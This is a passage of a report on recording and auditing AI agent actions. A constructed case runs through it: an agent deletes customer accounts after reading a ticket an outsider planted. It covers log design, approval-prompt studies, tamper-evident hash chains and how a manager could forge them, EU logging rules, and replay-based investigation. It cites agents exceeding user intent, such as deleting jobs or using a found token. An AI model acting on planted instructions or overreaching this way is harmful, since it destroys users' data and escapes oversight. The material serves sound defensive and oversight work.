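To fill the gaps a token leaves, a company has to record the engineer's words, the material the agent read and the command it produced from them. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations can ensure that agents log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions to a human authorisation. They also propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can consider their origin before it lets the agent act.

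Comments on NIST's concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on them. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should clearly separate "human intent and agent execution", Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, at first only for agents that companies run on their own systems. The concept paper doesn't list the fields a log entry should have, so for now a company that wants records that make this separation has to design them itself.

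### Eight fields for one action

The record should include the instruction verbatim, because a summary can omit important words. If software shortened the engineer's request to "clean up unused accounts", nobody could later see that she had written "inactive" and "test". The same field should include the agent's standing instructions, since the deployer may have written them without showing her.

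The permitted purpose states what the work is for and where the agent may do it. Somebody has to write it before the run, because an investigator should treat a purpose written after customers have complained as a defence.

The record of a tool call needs to include its arguments, which are the values the agent supplied, and ideally where each value came from. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the log contained only the job's number, it would look as if the user had picked that job.

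The policy decision identifies the rule that allowed the action, and it should include the rule's version because the rule may have changed since. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that each rule declare its source, the test it applies, when software checks it during a run and what happens if the test fails. An auditor could then establish which rules applied to each action and with what outcome. Besanson evaluates the scheme only on a simulated purchasing task. He also warns that a rule which misses some class of harmful action leaves a system "auditable against the wrong specification". The engineer's company had that problem, because its rule on deleting accounts didn't distinguish test accounts from live ones.

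The approval field should contain the approver's name and a copy of what the approver saw. For the inputs, the company should store the text that the agent read, with its author and source, rather than a link, because whoever planted the ticket may be able to edit it afterwards. The model and configuration field covers the exact model version, the agent's settings and the addresses of the systems it uses. The result field should list the affected accounts so that the company can restore them.

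The hypothetical entries below fill in these fields for each of the three histories. In all three, the agent searched for accounts with no login in the past 180 days and deleted them. This rule would have been reasonable in the test copy, because every account there is a test account.

| Field | The agent's own reading | Planted ticket | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Remove the inactive test accounts" | Same | Same |
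| Permitted purpose | Tidy up test data in the live database | Same | Tidy up test data in the test copy |
| Tool calls | Find accounts with no login for 180 days; delete all of them | Same | Same |
| Policy decision | Allowed, deletion rule version 7 | Same | Same |
| Approval | None required, none given | Same | Same |
| Inputs and origin | A colleague's ticket that repeats the request | An outsider's ticket that calls for deleting every account with no login for 180 days | A colleague's ticket that repeats the request |
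| Model and configuration | No change for a month; database address is live | Same | Someone changed the database address from the test copy to live the day before |
| Result | 3,000 accounts deleted | Same | Same |

Five of the eight rows are identical across the histories. The inputs distinguish the planted ticket from the other histories, because in that case they contain the 180-day rule in a stranger's words. The configuration distinguishes the history with the wrong setting, and the permitted purpose supports this by naming the test copy.

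No field directly identifies the 180-day rule as the agent's own interpretation. The investigator has to infer this by finding the rule in the tool call and checking that it appears in nothing the agent had read. This works only if the list of inputs is complete. If the company stored tickets but not web pages, a rule planted on a web page would look like the agent's own interpretation. The agent trace might also include the model's stated reason for choosing 180 days, but that is weaker evidence than the text of a ticket.

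Few developers seem to keep even part of such a record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 41, or 20 percent, reported logging or auditing the agents' actions. Some of the others may work for companies that log these actions without their involvement.

### Joining the record to the agent trace

These fields won't all be in one place. The database has the result, a policy server has the rule, and the software that runs the agent has the instruction and the inputs. Matching these records by time is unreliable, so they need a shared identifier.

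OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the data that programs produce about their own operation. In its scheme, a trace covers one piece of work and consists of spans, each of which is a timed step. Every span has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace and usually that of the step that started it. The project's conventions for generative AI name the steps of an agent's run, including `invoke_agent` for the run itself, `chat` for a call to the model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A constructed and simplified trace of the deletion case might be:

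```
trace=7c1e
  invoke_agent    account-cleanup-agent           14:01:12
    execute_tool  read_ticket        call=03      14:01:20
    chat          model call                      14:01:31
    execute_tool  find_accounts      call=04      14:01:44
    execute_tool  delete_accounts    call=05      14:02:05
```

If the database stores the same identifiers, its entry becomes:

```
14:02:07  user=engineer  agent=account-cleanup-agent  command="DELETE account 20417"  result=success  trace=7c1e  call=05
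```

The investigator can trace the deleted account to call 05, and from there to the search that selected the account and the ticket the agent read beforehand.

Web requests can carry the identifier in a standard header called `traceparent`, but a direct database connection has no such header. Some database libraries instead put the identifier in a comment inside the command. The comment reaches the log if the database records the full text of commands. In either case the sender supplies the identifier, so a faulty or compromised agent could supply the wrong one. A gateway between the agent and the database could add it more reliably.

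Companies often use these traces to find slow or broken software, and the usual settings suit that purpose. To save money, many keep only a sample of their traces, which may not include the one that covers the deletion. The generative AI conventions also advise against recording instructions and messages by default, because they may contain sensitive data. A company that accepts the defaults could have an outline of the run but no record of what the engineer asked for. The project still described these conventions as in development in the versions released in late 2025, so field names may have changed since.

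### How often people approve

An Anthropic engineering post said that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97 percent.

Such a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve about 97 of them. To find out whether reviewers read the requests, a researcher has to include one that they should refuse.

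Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action automatically, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

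Anthropic was arguing for turning that classifier on by default, so it had an interest in a poor human result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything of their own. An engineer with access to her employer's customer database might well check more carefully. Even if she rejected three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, she would still approve more than half of them.

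Academic surveys have found similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent, which wasn't significantly different statistically from that of other developers. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

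Warning people about the danger may not help much. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how much they approve.

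Asking people to set rules in advance hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who could write standing rules set most of them to "ask", so they were still prompted often. Their rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

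### When a click shows a decision

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post that draws on comments about the concept paper, says that thoughtless approval undermines the accountability it was supposed to provide. The post compares it to a known attack on logins, in which an intruder sends repeated authentication requests until the victim approves one to make them stop.

An approval counts as an informed decision only if the approver can see what will happen, has the time and knowledge to judge it, and is free to refuse. The agent must then do exactly what she approved.

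According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), many approval prompts show the command but not its effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports are in both groups).

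An approver also needs to see a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that gives the approver the user's task, the earlier steps, the raw command and a report of its effects. The system keeps the command's results only if the approver allows them, and it asks for a short reason with the decision. The approver is an AI model, but the same material would help a person, and a company could store it as a record of what that person saw. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, although careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely.

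Suppose the engineer's company had required her approval for the deletion. If the approval prompt had only repeated her request with a number added, her click would be weak evidence that she had agreed to delete any customers. If the prompt had also shown that the accounts were in the live database and that 1,200 of them had paid an invoice this year, she would have had a reason to stop, and her manager could fairly ask why she clicked anyway.

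Agent products also differ in how much a single approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems in commercial or public use, most of which ask the user to approve each command or tool call. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code. Codex asks for approval before the agent leaves its sandbox, an enclosed area in which it may act freely.

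People seem to read plans more critically. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, though many presumably do so because of quality and not danger. But an engineer who approves a plan to "find and remove inactive accounts" hasn't seen the accounts yet, so her approval shouldn't count as choosing them.

Users sometimes approve actions long before an agent takes them. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If the log records only "approved", an investigator can't tell whether the user decided that minute or months earlier. The public accounts of the AWS outage don't make this clear either. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that the user was tired.

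The approval field should therefore record whether a person approved this action, an earlier rule covered it or a classifier let it through. It could also include how long the prompt was on screen and how many other prompts the person had answered that hour. An approval after two seconds would be good evidence that the engineer hadn't checked 3,000 accounts, though taking two minutes wouldn't prove that she had.

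For a classifier, the record needs to include the classifier's version and the material it received. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results so that text planted in a file can't influence it. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. In the deletion case, a record of such a classifier's input wouldn't include the planted ticket, so the company would have to keep the agent's inputs separately.

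Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its study suggests that this review will work only if approval prompts are rare and informative. A company that knows its engineers approve nearly everything, and keeps the prompts mainly to record a name beside each action, is using them to shift blame onto the engineers.

### Trade reports and payment mandates

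Investment firms in the EU already have to identify the person or algorithm responsible when they report a securities trade to their regulator. Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the technical standard that the European Commission adopted in July 2016, requires separate fields for the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for execution. The European Securities and Markets Authority consulted on revising the standard in 2024, so the text now in force may differ.

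The original text requires a firm to give each algorithm a designation unique to its code or trading strategy. The firm must use the designation consistently and can't later give it to another algorithm. When a person and an algorithm both took part in executing a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible using criteria it set beforehand, so it can't wait for the trade to go wrong before choosing which to name.

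In the version of the deletion case with two agents, a similar report would name the cleanup agent for the decision and the database agent for the execution. This is more useful than a single user ID, but it doesn't explain the decision. An investigator can use a trading algorithm's designation to find code or a strategy to inspect, but an AI agent's designation leads to a model and some settings, which may be identical in a good run and a bad one. The investigator would still need the instruction and the inputs.

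The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, is newer and less tested. It addresses the other half of the problem, which is what the user authorised. The user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy. In the first published version, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. If the shopper later disputes the purchase, the shop and the payment company can compare it with the signed mandate.

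A company could adapt both kinds of mandate for deletions. A cart mandate would be a list of 3,000 account numbers signed by the engineer. She would probably sign it without reading it, so her signature would have the same weakness as any other click. An intent mandate would state the job's limits in advance: test accounts only, in the test copy, no more than 2,000 and before 14:30. The agent could then work without interrupting her, and software could check several of these conditions before each deletion.

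### Purposes and limits

The original intent mandate also has a field for an ordinary-language description of what the user wants. Software can store that description and prove that the user signed it, but checking whether a purchase matches it is much harder.

People leave out of ordinary requests whatever they take for granted. The engineer didn't say "and leave the customers alone" because a colleague wouldn't have needed to be told. She also didn't define "inactive". A program that checks the deletion against her request, usually another AI model, has to settle both points by itself. If it interprets "inactive" as 180 days without a login, as the agent did, it will let the deletion through.

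Anthropic's results show how hard this judgement is. Its classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic tested it on a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the full system let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which doesn't settle whether the agent may overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a way to reword the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

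Limits on the amount, target or number of records are much easier to check, because software only has to compare two values. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a program request permissions in more detail than a scope such as `accounts:delete` allows. Limiting the target to the test copy would have prevented the harm from the wrong setting.

How well a limit on the number of records works depends on when the software applies it. Of the 3,000 accounts that the agent selected, 1,800 were test accounts. Suppose the engineer had expected about that many and set a limit of 2,000. If the software counted the whole list before the first deletion, it would have refused the job, and she could have looked into the extra 1,000. If it counted deletions as they happened, it would have stopped only after deleting at least 200 live customer accounts, or about 800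 if the order was random. The limit also has to apply to the whole task, which is another use for a trace identifier. Otherwise the agent could send two batches of 1,500 and stay within the limit.

Even a well-placed limit can't distinguish a right deletion from a wrong one of the same size. If the agent had deleted 50 live customers and no test accounts, it would still have been far below the limit of 2,000. A travel-booking agent with a limit of €300 can book a €200 room for the wrong week. In such cases, a check against the limit would show compliance, and the company would need the engineer's own words to show that anything had gone wrong.

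## Keeping a record that others can trust

Suppose one of the 1,200 customers in the constructed deletion case sues, and the engineer's company produces a full record of the run. According to the record, an outsider's ticket called for the deletion. The customer's lawyer will want to know when the company wrote that entry. The company's staff ran the agent, wrote and stored the log, and printed the copy, and they would presumably rather blame an outsider than one of their own settings. Even if they are honest, the lawyer has no way to verify that.

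Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that a record that one party writes, stores and displays is good enough for debugging that party's software but not for settling a dispute about its behaviour. Both work for Aurite AI, which is piloting a record-keeping product, so they have an interest in the argument, but it holds regardless. If Replit had published a log of Lemkin's run, readers would still have had to trust Replit that nothing was missing.

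*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI models as agents, found no audit trail in 40 percent of the projects it examined. Only 5 percent had a tamper-evident audit trail, which lets a reader detect later changes.

### Where to make the record

A company can record an agent's actions in four places, and each gives it different evidence about the deletion.

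| Place | What the record could contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own process | The engineer's request, the ticket, the model's output and the tool calls | Whatever breaks or corrupts the agent can also corrupt the record |
| At a gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool calls, their arguments and the rule that allowed them | It misses any request that takes another route |
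| At the database | Every deletion that took effect, and the names in the token | It has no information about the ticket |
| With an outside custodian | Copies of what the company sent, and when they arrived | The custodian can't tell whether the copies are true or complete |

The agent's process is the only place where all the relevant text is available, but Oswal and Cadeddu think controls are weakest there, because the same team maintains the agent and the code that is supposed to watch it, often under the same deadline. The agent may even be able to change its own log. An agent told to free disk space, for example, could delete old log files without trying to hide anything.

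A company can put a different team in charge of a gateway, which makes a quiet change harder. But the gateway could easily miss a request like the one the PocketOS agent sent to Railway with a token it had found. The company must also decide what happens when the gateway fails. Oswal and Cadeddu would stop the agents, and they admit that a gateway outage would then stop every agent.

The database's log is the best evidence of what the agent deleted. This evidence is stronger if another company runs the database, as Railway did for PocketOS, because the deployer then can't edit the log on its own. In the deletion case, the engineer's company runs both the agent and the database.

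An outside custodian doesn't observe events directly, and the company probably pays it. Still, a company that wanted to rewrite last month's log would need the custodian's cooperation. Oswal and Cadeddu go further by letting customers export their records and check them with an independent program, without using Aurite's systems. This protects customers against Aurite, but it does less for a person whose account a customer has deleted, because she would still depend on that customer to hand over the export.

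### A chain of three records

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new records but does not allow changes or deletions. It prevents most accidents, but outsiders still have to trust the administrator, who may be able to lift the restriction or copy the records to a new store with a few changes.

A hash chain makes some of these changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

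$$h_i = H(r_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the text of record $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ means joining two texts together.

The following chain is constructed. Real hashes are much longer, usually 64 characters.

```
1  14:01:20  read_ticket      author=outsider     previous=0000  hash=a31f
2  14:01:44  find_accounts    no login 180 days   previous=a31f  hash=7be2
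3  14:02:05  delete_accounts  3000 accounts       previous=7be2  hash=c904
```

Suppose a manager wants to hide the fact that outsiders could write to the agent. He changes the author of the ticket to a colleague:

```
1  14:01:20  read_ticket      author=colleague    previous=0000  hash=5d0c
2  14:01:44  find_accounts    no login 180 days   previous=a31f  hash=7be2
3  14:02:05  delete_accounts  3000 accounts       previous=7be2  hash=c904
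```

The first record now has the hash `5d0c`, but the second still contains `a31f`. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The manager can get rid of it by recomputing the rest of the chain, which takes a computer a fraction of a second:

```
1  14:01:20  read_ticket      author=colleague    previous=0000  hash=5d0c
2  14:01:44  find_accounts    no login 180 days   previous=5d0c  hash=e816
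3  14:02:05  delete_accounts  3000 accounts       previous=e816  hash=42fb
```

The altered chain is as consistent as the original. A reader would notice the change only if she knew that the last hash used to be `c904`, so a hash chain kept only within the company mainly detects careless forgeries.

Digital signatures make forgery harder. If a separate service signs each record with a private key, the manager can't validly sign his new versions without access to that service. Oswal and Cadeddu keep each customer's key in a system that never releases it. But such a system will sign whatever an authorised program sends. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again.

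The remedy is to let somebody outside the company hold `c904`. The company could send its latest hash and the number of records so far to a custodian every minute. The custodian wouldn't need to see the records, and to avoid detection the manager would have to make his change before the next hash went out.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. This ranking is slightly too simple. If a company signs each record separately without chaining them, someone can remove one without leaving a gap. A company that controls the only signing key can also reach the top level without giving outsiders much reason to trust its records.

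### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the records since some point, but the records may already have been false by then. If the ticket system lets outsiders type any name in the author field, the first record might contain `author=colleague`. Every hash and signature would be correct, and an investigator would look for the wrong person. A compromised agent could also write false entries as it worked, and the company would protect them along with the true ones.

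A chain also can't show that it is complete. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that, in a short test of a signed chain, verification caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. It didn't catch entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the constructed example, somebody could remove the third record and the first two would still pass every check, leaving no sign that the agent had deleted anything. A custodian who kept a count of the records would notice the removal.

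No custodian can notice an action that the company never recorded. To find such actions, an auditor has to compare records from different places, such as the gateway's list of tool calls and the database's list of deletions. *Mandato* (2026) proposes testing this by restarting the gateway and interrupting its decision service, then counting how many of the calls that reached the tools also appear in the log. The test is still a plan, with a target of 100 percent and no results yet. The comparison also works only for actions that another system records. If the ticket system doesn't log who reads a ticket, the agent's own record is the only evidence that it read one.

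A company can also mislead people by choosing which records to hand over. If it exported everything from 14:01:30 onwards, each record would verify but the ticket would be missing. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want every export to state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and to be marked incomplete if the software can't tell. They got this wrong in their own system at first. For fifty days, their verifier also reported that it was ready while checking nothing. A company can guard against this by periodically altering a record in a test copy and checking whether anyone gets an alert.

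### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues report measurements of their own program, Aegis, which sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis scans the arguments of each tool call for signs of danger, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It keeps a signed, hash-chained record of what it does.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). The median delay over 1,000 consecutive calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

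The delay is the most convincing of these results. For an agent that makes 400 tool calls in a run, it would add about

$$400 \times 8.3\ \text{ms} = 3.32\ \text{s}$$

The true total depends on the mean, which the paper doesn't give, but even at 23.1 milliseconds per call it would be only 9.2 seconds. Nian and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds. If the agent makes one model call for each tool call, the run takes at least 400 seconds anyway, and the extra 3.3 seconds adds less than 1 percent.

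False alarms could take much more time. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent, Aegis would flag about five harmless calls in the run. If a person took two minutes to clear each one, the agent would wait about ten minutes in total.

The perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence. People selected the 48 attacks for the test, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for one that isn't in the set. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a program that misses 6 percent of such attacks would have a roughly one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. The harmless calls included database searches, file reads and text processing. The paper's description doesn't mention legitimate deletions, so it's hard to know how often Aegis would stop an engineer who wanted to remove test accounts.

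Hashing and signing account for very little of the delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds for writing one record to a hash chain, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure* measured about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request, most of it spent verifying signatures. Aegis also sends each call to a separate program and waits for the reply.

These figures may be worse on a busy system, because each record needs the hash of the one before it, so agents have to queue. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a way to reduce this delay, in which the agent proceeds as soon as its record is safely stored and the record is signed shortly afterwards. But until the record is signed, somebody could change it without leaving a trace. They rightly treat this as a decision about security as well as speed.

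Setting up the system also takes a lot of work. In Oswal and Cadeddu's experience, an agent with all these controls needs several times as much code as one without them, though most of the code can be reused for the next agent. They concede that simple checks inside the agent's process are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation and will never have its actions examined by an outsider. The agent in the deletion case arguably met the first two conditions at first, but not once it had deleted the accounts of 1,200 outsiders.

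### EU rules on keeping logs

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that are part of certain regulated products. An agent that removes test accounts probably isn't one of them.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. Providers, roughly what this report calls developers, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*, an unofficial copy of the text. The European Commission's *Article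 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. In both cases, other laws can change the period, particularly those on personal data.

None of these articles mentions hash chains, signatures or outside custody. A company could therefore meet the six-month requirement by keeping its logs in a database that its own staff can edit.

The duties don't apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by Annex I. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, also clarifies that a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling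 the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For some products, the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who review results, but only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. These are remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Guides to the Act often wrongly extend this requirement to every high-risk system. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* does so, as does BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, which its publisher marks as unfinished.

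Even for those systems, the clause covers the people who verify a match, not the person who asked for the search. A similar rule for agents would require the company to identify anyone who approved the deletion, but not to record the engineer's name or her request.

### The case against recording everything

A full record of an agent's work contains a lot of information that a company should be careful about keeping. In the deletion case, it would include the details of 1,200 customers, and perhaps anything a customer wrote in a ticket about her health or debts. It could also include trade secrets, such as source code and the agent's standing instructions.

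Full traces are also a security risk. If PocketOS had kept a complete trace, the token that the agent found in a file might well have ended up in the log, where more people, and perhaps another agent, could read it.

Employees have their own reasons to object. A record of everything the engineer asks an agent to do also shows how she spends her day and which questions she was embarrassed to ask a colleague. Her employer may collect it for investigations and later use it to judge her performance. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't require them to explain what the logs contain. Staff who dislike the recording may switch to an agent on their own account, which leaves the company with no record of what the agent does.

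The cost of storage is a weaker objection. If a run makes 400 calls to a model and the company saves the 200 kilobytes it sends in each call, the run takes up 80 megabytes. A thousand such runs a day would add up to about 15 terabytes in six months. The company could store much less by saving each passage once and referring to it by its hash, because each call usually repeats most of the conversation so far.

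Nian and colleagues respond that privacy and cost affect how a company should design its records but don't justify keeping no records. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details and encrypting the rest. This is reasonable, but they admit they haven't established which of these methods would leave a record good enough for an audit.

Redaction means removing sensitive details before storing the record. Software can recognise many tokens and card numbers by their format, but it will miss some and remove other things by mistake. It could easily remove the name and address of whoever wrote the ticket, which are the evidence that the ticket came from outside. Replacing each name with a consistent alias avoids some of this loss, but somebody then has to protect the list that links aliases to names.

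When Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses an action because it doesn't recognise it, it records the names of the parameters but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. This strict redaction makes sense for an action that never happened. If it were applied to the search in the deletion case, the record would show that the agent had set a time limit for inactivity, but not that the limit was 180 days, which an investigator needs to know.

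A hash chain makes it harder to delete data later. If a customer asks the company to erase her data and the company deletes it from a record, that record no longer matches its hash. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. But someone could still identify a deleted email address by hashing likely addresses and looking for a match, so the company should add a random value to each text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. An auditor can then see that a text was recorded but can't tell what it said.

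Sealed access keeps the full record but restricts who can read it. The company could encrypt its traces, require two people to open one, perhaps a security manager and a staff representative, and log every opening. A custodian could then store the encrypted traces without learning any trade secrets. Sealed access answers the objection about surveillance better than redaction does, provided the staff representative is free to refuse. However, it slows down an investigation while an agent may still be deleting accounts, and the evidence becomes unreadable if the company loses the key.

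With tiered retention, the company deletes the most sensitive material first. It might keep full traces for 30 days, a shorter record of each action for six months, and the hashes for several years. It could keep full traces longer when an agent has deleted data or spent money, and suspend all deletion once it learns of an incident.

In the deletion case, the agent chose accounts that nobody had used for 180 days, so the customers who lost them were the ones least likely to notice. Someone who logs in once every two years to renew a contract might discover the loss a year later. By then the company would have only the hashes and could no longer find out whether the ticket had called for the deletion.

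## Finding the cause after the harm

Suppose one of the 1,200 customers in the constructed deletion case complains the same afternoon, while the company still has its full traces. Its investigators have to find out which history occurred. They save the records that will disappear soonest, join the audit log to the agent trace and build a timeline. Then they look for the first step that departed from the task. To test each suspected cause, they rerun the agent with one input changed at a time.

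### Saving and joining the records

The investigators should revoke the agent's token to prevent further deletions but leave its machine running, because a restart could wipe the temporary files where the agent kept its notes.

Next the investigators copy whatever will change or expire soonest, starting with the ticket, which its author may still be able to edit. They also need the agent's settings and their change history, its standing instructions, the trace, and the authorisation server's records. The company that hosts the model may have its own logs of the run, so the investigators should ask it to keep them and to say how long that exact version of the model will stay available. They also need a copy of the database as the agent left it, before anyone restores the customers' accounts.

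Investigators then match each deletion in the database log to a tool call in the trace. If both records contain the same identifier, such as `trace=7c1e`, they can search for it. Otherwise, they have to match account numbers and times, after checking the difference between the two systems' clocks. If the database's clock ran a minute slow, the accounts would seem to have been deleted before the agent looked them up.

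Any logged action missing from the agent's trace needs an explanation. If the database logged 3,000 account deletions and the trace shows only 2,960, either the trace is incomplete or something other than the agent deleted the remaining 40.

The timeline below is constructed. In this version of the case, the investigators find both an outsider's text and a changed setting.

| Time | Source | Event |
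|---|---|---|
| 16:10 the day before | Settings history | A colleague changes the agent's database address from the test copy to the live database |
| 11:40 | Ticket system | An outsider adds a paragraph that calls for deleting every account with no login for 180 days |
| 14:01:12 | Agent trace | The engineer's request starts the run |
| 14:01:20 | Agent trace | The agent reads the ticket |
| 14:01:44 | Agent trace | The agent searches for accounts with no login for 180 days |
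| 14:02:05 | Agent trace | The agent calls the deletion tool with 3,000 accounts |
| 14:02:07 | Database log | Account 20417 disappears |

A timeline that began with the engineer's request would have missed both.

### The first departure from the task

The investigators read the trace forwards and compare each step with the request to remove inactive test accounts. Reading a ticket is a normal part of the job. The search at 14:01:44 is the first step that departs from the request, because it selects accounts by login date without restricting the results to test accounts. The agent calls the deletion tool 21 seconds later.

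Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. The search qualifies because limiting it to test accounts would have spared the customers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider each component's role. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake but didn't, they attribute the failure to the missed check. Suppose the cleanup agent had passed its list to a second agent to check for paying customers. Zhang and colleagues would blame the cleanup agent's search, while Chen and colleagues would blame the second agent's check. A company that wants to prevent a repeat probably needs to fix both.

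Investigators who find the right step still can't tell the three histories apart, because the agent ran the same search in each. To learn why it ran that search, they have to change what it was given.

### Replaying the run

In a replay, investigators give the agent the same instruction, settings and reading material, but it works on a restored copy of the database with tools that can't affect anything outside the test. They should first run the replay several times without changing anything. If the deletion never recurs, either the records lack something the agent had or the original outcome was rare. In both cases, they will learn little from later comparisons.

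They can then replace the outsider's paragraph with harmless text of about the same length and leave the rest of the ticket unchanged. Removing the whole ticket would be a worse test, because the agent would also lose any legitimate information in it. The investigators should decide beforehand what counts as a repeat, such as an attempt to delete the records of at least 100 live customers, so that nobody adjusts the definition after seeing the results.

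Here are constructed results for 20 replays under each combination. Each entry counts the runs in which the agent tried to delete live customers.

| Database address | With the planted text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Test copy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On the live database, the rate was 85 percent with the planted text and 5 percent without it. If the text had no effect, a split this lopsided in the same direction would occur about once in five million such tests. The investigators can also estimate the share of deletions that depended on the text:

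$$\frac{0.85 - 0.05}{0.85} \approx 0.94$$

On these figures, about 94 percent of the deletions in runs with the text wouldn't have happened without it. This assumes that the replays resemble the original run and that the text never prevented a deletion. With only twenty runs, the true deletion rates could also plausibly be as low as 62 percent with the text and as high as 25 percent without it, which would lower the share to about 60 percent.

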